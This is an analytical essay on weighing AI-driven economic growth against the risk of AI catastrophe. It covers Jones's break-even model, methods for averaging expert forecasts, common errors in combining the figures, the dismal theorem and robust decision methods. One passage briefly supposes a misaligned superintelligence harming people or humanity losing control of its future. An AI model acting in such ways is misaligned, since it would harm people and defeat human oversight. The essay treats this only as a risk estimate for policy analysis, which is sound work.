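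If AI progresses rapidly, the median AI expert expects the economy to grow 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with an overall forecast of 3.0%. The risk panel's median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 also rises, from 2% overall to 5% with rapid progress.

In Jones's model of a one-time risk, permanently raising growth from 3.0% to 5.3% would justify an extra extinction risk of about 1.9% if γ is 2, and about 13% under log utility. With an extra catastrophe risk of about 3%, rapid progress would be worthwhile under log utility but not at γ = 2 if the catastrophe meant extinction. If it killed exactly a tenth of humanity, and we counted the loss as a tenth as large, the extra risk would be equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.3%, and rapid progress would look worthwhile in both cases.

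This calculation is very rough because the two groups of experts were different people, the growth forecasts cover only five years, and the overall view mixes several levels of capability. At γ = 2, the answer also depends on whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity or everyone, which the panel's question does not specify. A better survey would have each person estimate growth, health, the probability of catastrophe and the number of deaths under each of Karger's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

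## Errors in combining the two sides

An analyst with reasonable estimates of the prize and the danger can still reach the wrong conclusion by combining them badly. Some mistakes change the result by a few per cent, while others reverse it.

### Large gains and large dangers in the same worlds

An estimate of extinction risk should assume the same kind of AI as the growth it is weighed against. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is modest, with a 0.1% risk of extinction, and a 20% chance that it is transformative, with a 10% risk. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, which is well below Jones's break-even risk of 4.9% for 10% growth when γ is 2. Comparing these two figures is a mistake, because only transformative AI could bring 10% growth, and its 10% risk is about twice the break-even.

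Jones's model of a one-time risk shows how large the error is. With γ = 2, welfare per person is 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. In the table, modest AI is assumed to raise growth from 2% to 3%, which gives welfare per person of 330.

| World | Welfare if people survive | Extinction risk | Expected gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest AI (80% chance) | 330 | 0.1% | +4.7 |
| Transformative AI (20% chance) | 341.7 | 10% | −17.5 |
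| Both, weighted by their chances | | | +0.2 |
| Mistaken sum: 10% growth at the overall risk | 341.7 | 2.1% | +9.6 |

The correct total is barely above zero, but it averages two worlds that require opposite decisions. A government that could accept modest AI and stop before transformative AI would expect to gain 0.8 × 4.7, or 3.7. The fix is to calculate the total for each world separately before weighting the results, and then to consider whether the government will know which world it is in before the danger arrives.

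An analyst using published forecasts could easily combine a benefit and a risk that assume different rates of AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the growth that economists expect if AI progresses rapidly. The matching risk figure is the risk panel's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. The panel's overall figure of 2% would understate the risk, because it mostly reflects scenarios with slower progress, which are more likely.

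### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose five experts put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2% and the mean is 12.5%. An analyst could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which involves converting each probability into odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. Converted back into a probability, the result is 2.5%. If the break-even risk is 4.9%, the risk is low enough to go ahead by the median or the geometric mean, but too high by the mean.

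The three averages also respond differently to extreme opinions.

| Estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 2% | 0.6% | 12.5% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 20.5% |

One very confident sceptic can reduce the geometric mean by a factor of four while hardly affecting the arithmetic mean, which is much more sensitive to one very worried expert.

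*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine estimates depends on where they come from. The mean is correct if exactly one of several rival accounts is true and nobody knows which. If the experts all started from the same probability and then saw independent evidence, the analyst should multiply their odds, after correcting for the shared starting point. If the five experts above had started from 50%, this method would put the risk at about one in 88 million. It is a poor fit here because people who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and watched the same systems, so their evidence is not independent.

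The choice of method matters more when a decision depends on a small probability. In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, a system sends an answer for human review if the combined probability of a fault is higher than the review's cost as a share of the loss it would prevent. When that share was 50%, four methods performed equally well. When it was 20%, taking the mean led to about 10% more avoidable expense than the best method. Decisions about AI may depend on thresholds of only a few per cent.

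The computer scientist Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses a monster hiding under one of three beds to illustrate the case for combining odds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither found it. Each therefore gives the third bed a chance of about 50%, and the arithmetic mean of their forecasts is the same. The geometric mean gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible because it gives proper weight to an expert who has a reason to rule something out. A sceptic's 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe might rest on such a reason, or only on a habit of giving low numbers.

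Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always worse than the best available method, because it doesn't combine each forecaster's information. They recommend moving the average further from the starting point. Neyman's example of a coin with an unknown bias shows when this helps. Two experts who have each seen one flip land heads will both give a two-thirds chance of heads next time. That is right if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the chance is three-quarters.

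A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each a probability of 32.5%, so they add up to only 97.5%. The post also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of income, the difference between a 1% and a 3% risk is worth two years of income, while the difference between 0.01% and 0.0000001% is worth about four days. The geometric mean gives the second difference far more weight than the first.

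Commenters on the post replied with data from Metaculus, a forecasting site, where medians and averages based on odds have been more accurate than the mean. Neyman reports similar findings from other research. This evidence supports combining odds when people forecast the same event from overlapping information, but it comes from questions that have already been answered, so it can't show which average works best for an unprecedented event about which experts hold rival theories.

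For a decision about AI, debating how much weight the most worried expert deserves may be more productive than debating which average to use. In the example, that expert accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points in the mean. If the other four share the remaining weight equally, the mean stays above 4.9% as long as the worried expert gets more than 3.7% of the weight. The government then has to decide whether there is at least a one-in-27 chance that this expert is right.

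An expert who gives a high risk may also expect a very large prize. Averaging the risks and the prizes separately would ignore this correlation, so it is better to do the full calculation for each expert and then combine the results.

### Mismatched periods, populations and definitions

A prize and a loss can cover different people or periods even when both are in dollars. The table compares the growth section's case of 10% growth for 20 years followed by a lasting lead with the values of lives given earlier.

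| Prize | Loss | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| US output in all future years, discounted at 3%: $9.3 quadrillion | Americans alive today: $3.4 quadrillion | 73% |
| US output in all future years, discounted at 5%: $2.5 quadrillion | Americans alive today: $3.4 quadrillion | 42% |
| World output over 40 years, discounted at 5%: $5.4 quadrillion | Americans alive today: $3.4 quadrillion | 61% |
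| US output over 40 years, discounted at 5%: $1.4 quadrillion | Americans alive today: $3.4 quadrillion | 29% |
| World output over 40 years, discounted at 5%: $5.4 quadrillion | Everyone alive today, at $1.6 million each: $13 quadrillion | 29% |

Only the last two rows compare roughly the same people over the same period. The top two include income for people not yet born but leave their lives out of the loss. Even 29% is much too high for most purposes, because adding up dollars assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to someone five times richer. Jones's model, in which an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, gives 4.9% at γ = 2, even with 10% growth that never ends.

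Comparing an annual hazard directly with a one-time break-even probability understates the risk. A hazard of 1% a year is below a one-time break-even of 4.9%, but at that rate the cumulative risk passes 4.9% in five years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out how to get from the probability of a catastrophe to the probability of an existential outcome:

existential risk = (chance of catastrophe × chance that it becomes existential) + chance of an existential outcome without that catastrophe

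The median expert forecasts a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If one in five such disasters led to extinction or something as bad, they would contribute 1 percentage point to existential risk. If there were also a 2% chance that people permanently lost control of their future without mass deaths, the total existential risk would be 3%. Using the 5% as the existential risk would overstate it, and counting only the mass-death disasters that become existential would leave out two-thirds of it.

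Treating every misaligned AI as a catastrophe is also a mistake. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones and others who weigh growth against existential risk assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If there is a 20% chance of such a system and a 50% chance that it would be disastrous, the probability of catastrophe is 10%.

Studies may even assess different technologies. O'Neill and colleagues' chart of world GDP per head shows five futures, each from a separate study, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. The lowest growth estimates are for systems like GPT-4, while the extinction scenario involves superintelligence. An analyst who used a low growth estimate as the prize and the extinction scenario as the loss would be comparing the benefits of one technology with the dangers of another.

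### Choosing the wrong alternative

In the first section's example, with a prize of 10 years of income, a loss of 100 years of income and a risk of 5%, going ahead with AI is worth 4.5 years of income more than never having it. But if a government holds back, advanced AI may be developed anyway. The table shows how the answer depends on what would happen if the government held back, using a discount rate of 5%.

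| If the government holds back | Value of holding back | Advantage of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds the AI | 0 | +4.5 |
| The same AI arrives in ten years, still with a 5% risk | 2.8 | +1.7 |
| The same AI arrives in ten years, with a 2% risk | 4.8 | −0.3 |
| A rival builds it now with a 5% risk, and the country gets a prize of 6 | 0.7 | +3.8 |

Jones compares building AI with never building it. If the same AI will arrive later anyway, hurrying adds only the benefit of having it sooner, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to hurry.

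People sometimes compare going ahead with one alternative when they count the risk and another when they count the prize. They leave out the risk, arguing that a rival would create it anyway, but still count the whole prize. In the last row, this would make going ahead look worth 9.5 years of income (95% of 10). But if the rival would build the AI anyway, the country would get some of the benefits without going ahead. Going ahead adds only 4 years to its prize, which is worth 3.8 years after allowing for the risk.

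The government can correct this error by fully describing what would happen under each option, including who builds AI, when and how safely, and then estimating both the prize and the risk from that description. If nobody knows what a rival would do, the government can weight several possibilities by their probability.

### Counting the risk twice, or too little

A growth forecast can describe the economy if people survive, or it can average over all possible futures, including those with a catastrophe. In the same example, the prize if people survive is 10, and the average over all futures is 4.5. If an analyst mistook the 4.5 for the prize and applied the 5% risk again, the result would be 0.95 × 4.5 − 0.05 × 100, or about −0.7, which would wrongly make the gamble look bad.

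The opposite mistake is to treat growth that depends on survival as certain. In Wolfers's example of 10% growth with a 33% chance of extinction, the prize under log utility is 3.8 and the loss is 6. Subtracting a third of the loss from the full prize gives +1.8. But people enjoy the prize only if they survive, so it should first be multiplied by the 67% chance of survival, which lowers the result to about +0.6.

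Jones avoids both mistakes by multiplying welfare in a world with AI by the chance of survival and comparing the result with welfare in a world without AI. Death has a value of zero in his model, so this multiplication already includes the whole loss. If he also subtracted the risk times the value of the lives lost, the break-even risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%.

The discount rate can also cause double counting. The British Treasury's standard rate, for example, has long included about one percentage point for the chance that a catastrophe or other major upheaval wipes out a project's benefits. Suppose an analyst uses a 2% discount rate, half of which is an allowance for extinction. A benefit 40 years away is counted at 45% of its full value. Multiplying again by the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk of extinction would wrongly reduce that to 30%.

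Survey medians are usually closer to forecasts that assume survival, because adding a 5% chance of disaster to a wide range of growth rates hardly changes the median, although it may lower the average a lot. It is therefore reasonable to apply the catastrophe risk once to the growth medians in Karger's survey. But the economists' overall forecast already allows for their doubts about rapid progress, so multiplying its extra growth by the 14% chance they give to rapid progress would count those doubts twice.

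### Adding national advantages together

A military lead is a positional good, so a world total should count only the benefits that don't come at another country's expense. A national total can include the whole advantage, but it should then use that country's own losses in a catastrophe and its own chance of winning the lead.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The economist Martin Weitzman published his "dismal theorem" in a 2009 paper on climate change. Under the theorem, people today should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future if two conditions hold. The probability of disasters must fall only slowly as their severity increases, which statisticians call a fat tail, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero.

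Weitzman thought fat tails were likely when people have little experience to learn from, because they then have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under a bell curve.

The curve with γ = 2, on which wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, shows how the result arises. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that cuts consumption to a tenth of today's, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that cuts it to a hundredth, and so on without end. Wellbeing falls by 9 units in the first disaster and by 99 in the second. Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before but about ten times worse, so each adds roughly 0.1 to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. If each disaster were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be only about 0.1.

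William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the conditions are very restrictive. He also said the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, which no society would accept. Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable. He showed that if its value has a limit, willingness to pay is finite, and a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify paying more than a thin one would.

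Even if extinction is possible, the expected loss is finite as long as nobody can lose more than their life. In Jones's model, life today is worth 6 units, so that is the most anyone can lose. With that limit, the expected loss from the endless list of disasters is at most 0.07. Weitzman recognised that some limit was needed, but he thought the answer would depend heavily on where economists set it. He took the theorem as a warning against trusting cost-benefit estimates that leave out the tail, and did not conclude that society should spend everything it has.

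Counting future generations can again make the decision depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. If ten quadrillion people might live after us, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives on average, which makes almost any precaution worthwhile. But a one-in-a-billion chance that AI would save humanity from an asteroid or a plague also saves ten million lives on average.

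Ignoring very small probabilities can hide a large risk. If a thousand separate projects each carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction, the total risk would be about 1%, even though each project's risk seemed small enough to ignore. It is better to group related risks, set an explicit limit on the loss, and show how the conclusion changes with that limit. Many published estimates of AI risk are between 1% and 10%, so a case for caution need not rely on tiny probabilities.

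### Who makes the estimates

AI companies have a commercial interest in forecasts of a large prize. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) writes that AI could bring growth "on a scale the modern world hasn't seen", but also warns that many workers may struggle to absorb the effects. The company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said his team's work includes weighing the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

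The line between companies and independent researchers has also become less clear. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026. Some observers worry that corporate backing can distort how researchers approach their work.

Jones finished both of his papers on AI risk before he joined the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, in mid-2026, and the 2023 paper lists nothing to disclose, so his current job is little reason to doubt them. The growth scenarios he helped write for the institute in 2026 call for more caution. According to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, he also co-leads a group advising the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. One of the other two leaders is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

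The likely direction of bias is less clear for estimates of danger. A low estimate could help a company avoid regulation, while a high one could make its products seem more powerful or justify rules that burden its competitors. Campaigners for a ban may prefer high estimates too.

One way to handle forecasts from parties with a stake in the outcome is to test how much they change the result. In Jones's model with γ = 2, where utility is bounded, replacing 10% growth with 5% lowers the break-even risk from 4.9% to 3.2%. Under log utility, the same change halves it, from 36% to 18%. So with bounded utility, a company would distort the decision less by doubling its growth forecast than by halving its risk estimate. Outside researchers can check anyone's formula, but they need access to a company's systems to judge many of its safety claims.

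### Should such sums guide policy?

Rough numbers are very useful when one side of the comparison is far larger than the other. In Platypus Economics, Wolfers compares the trillions of dollars invested in AI with stakes in the quadrillions or more to argue that society should be more comfortable with losing the bet that the American economy has made on AI. His figures could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing this conclusion.

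Two officials who write down their calculations can also find out whether they disagree about the risk, the growth or the value of life. If they argue only in words, each may think the other is reckless or timid.

Critics worry that such calculations give a false sense of precision. "4.9%" looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without mentioning that it depends on assuming 10% growth, a particular utility curve and a year of life worth six years of consumption. A precise figure can also lead readers to overlook what the analyst left out. Wolfers says that how to share AI's gains is an ethical question, and that his training as an economist gives him no special authority to answer it. O'Neill and colleagues question the prize itself, citing research that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met.

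Decision-makers still face the choice if they refuse to calculate. But the criticism of these calculations is a good reason to publish ranges and assumptions along with any break-even risk, and to be suspicious of a decision that depends on whether the risk is 4% or 5%.

Robust decision methods are an alternative when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed one version in the early 2000s, mainly for long-term planning. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, look for conditions where it fails, and then try to design a policy that does tolerably well in most of them.

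The table applies a simple method of this kind to the example with a prize of 10 and a loss of 100. The government can go ahead, forgo AI, or spend two years on a study that detects half of dangerous technologies and never rejects a safe one. "Regret" is how much worse a policy is than the best policy for the same level of risk.

| Policy | Value at 1% risk | Value at 5% risk | Value at 20% risk | Largest regret |
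|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 8.9 | 4.5 | −12 | 12 |
| Study for two years, then decide | 8.5 | 6.3 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Forgo AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |

A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose the study, without having to decide which of the three risks was most likely. A government that cared only about the worst result would forgo AI, since that is the only policy that never results in a loss. Robust methods can therefore lead to different choices, and the government has to choose between the methods.

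They also depend on which futures the analysts include. If the table had a column for a 60% risk, going ahead would be worth −56 and the study −23.6, so forgoing AI would have the smallest maximum regret. To decide whether to add that column, the government would have to judge whether a 60% risk is a serious possibility, which requires much the same evidence as estimating its probability.
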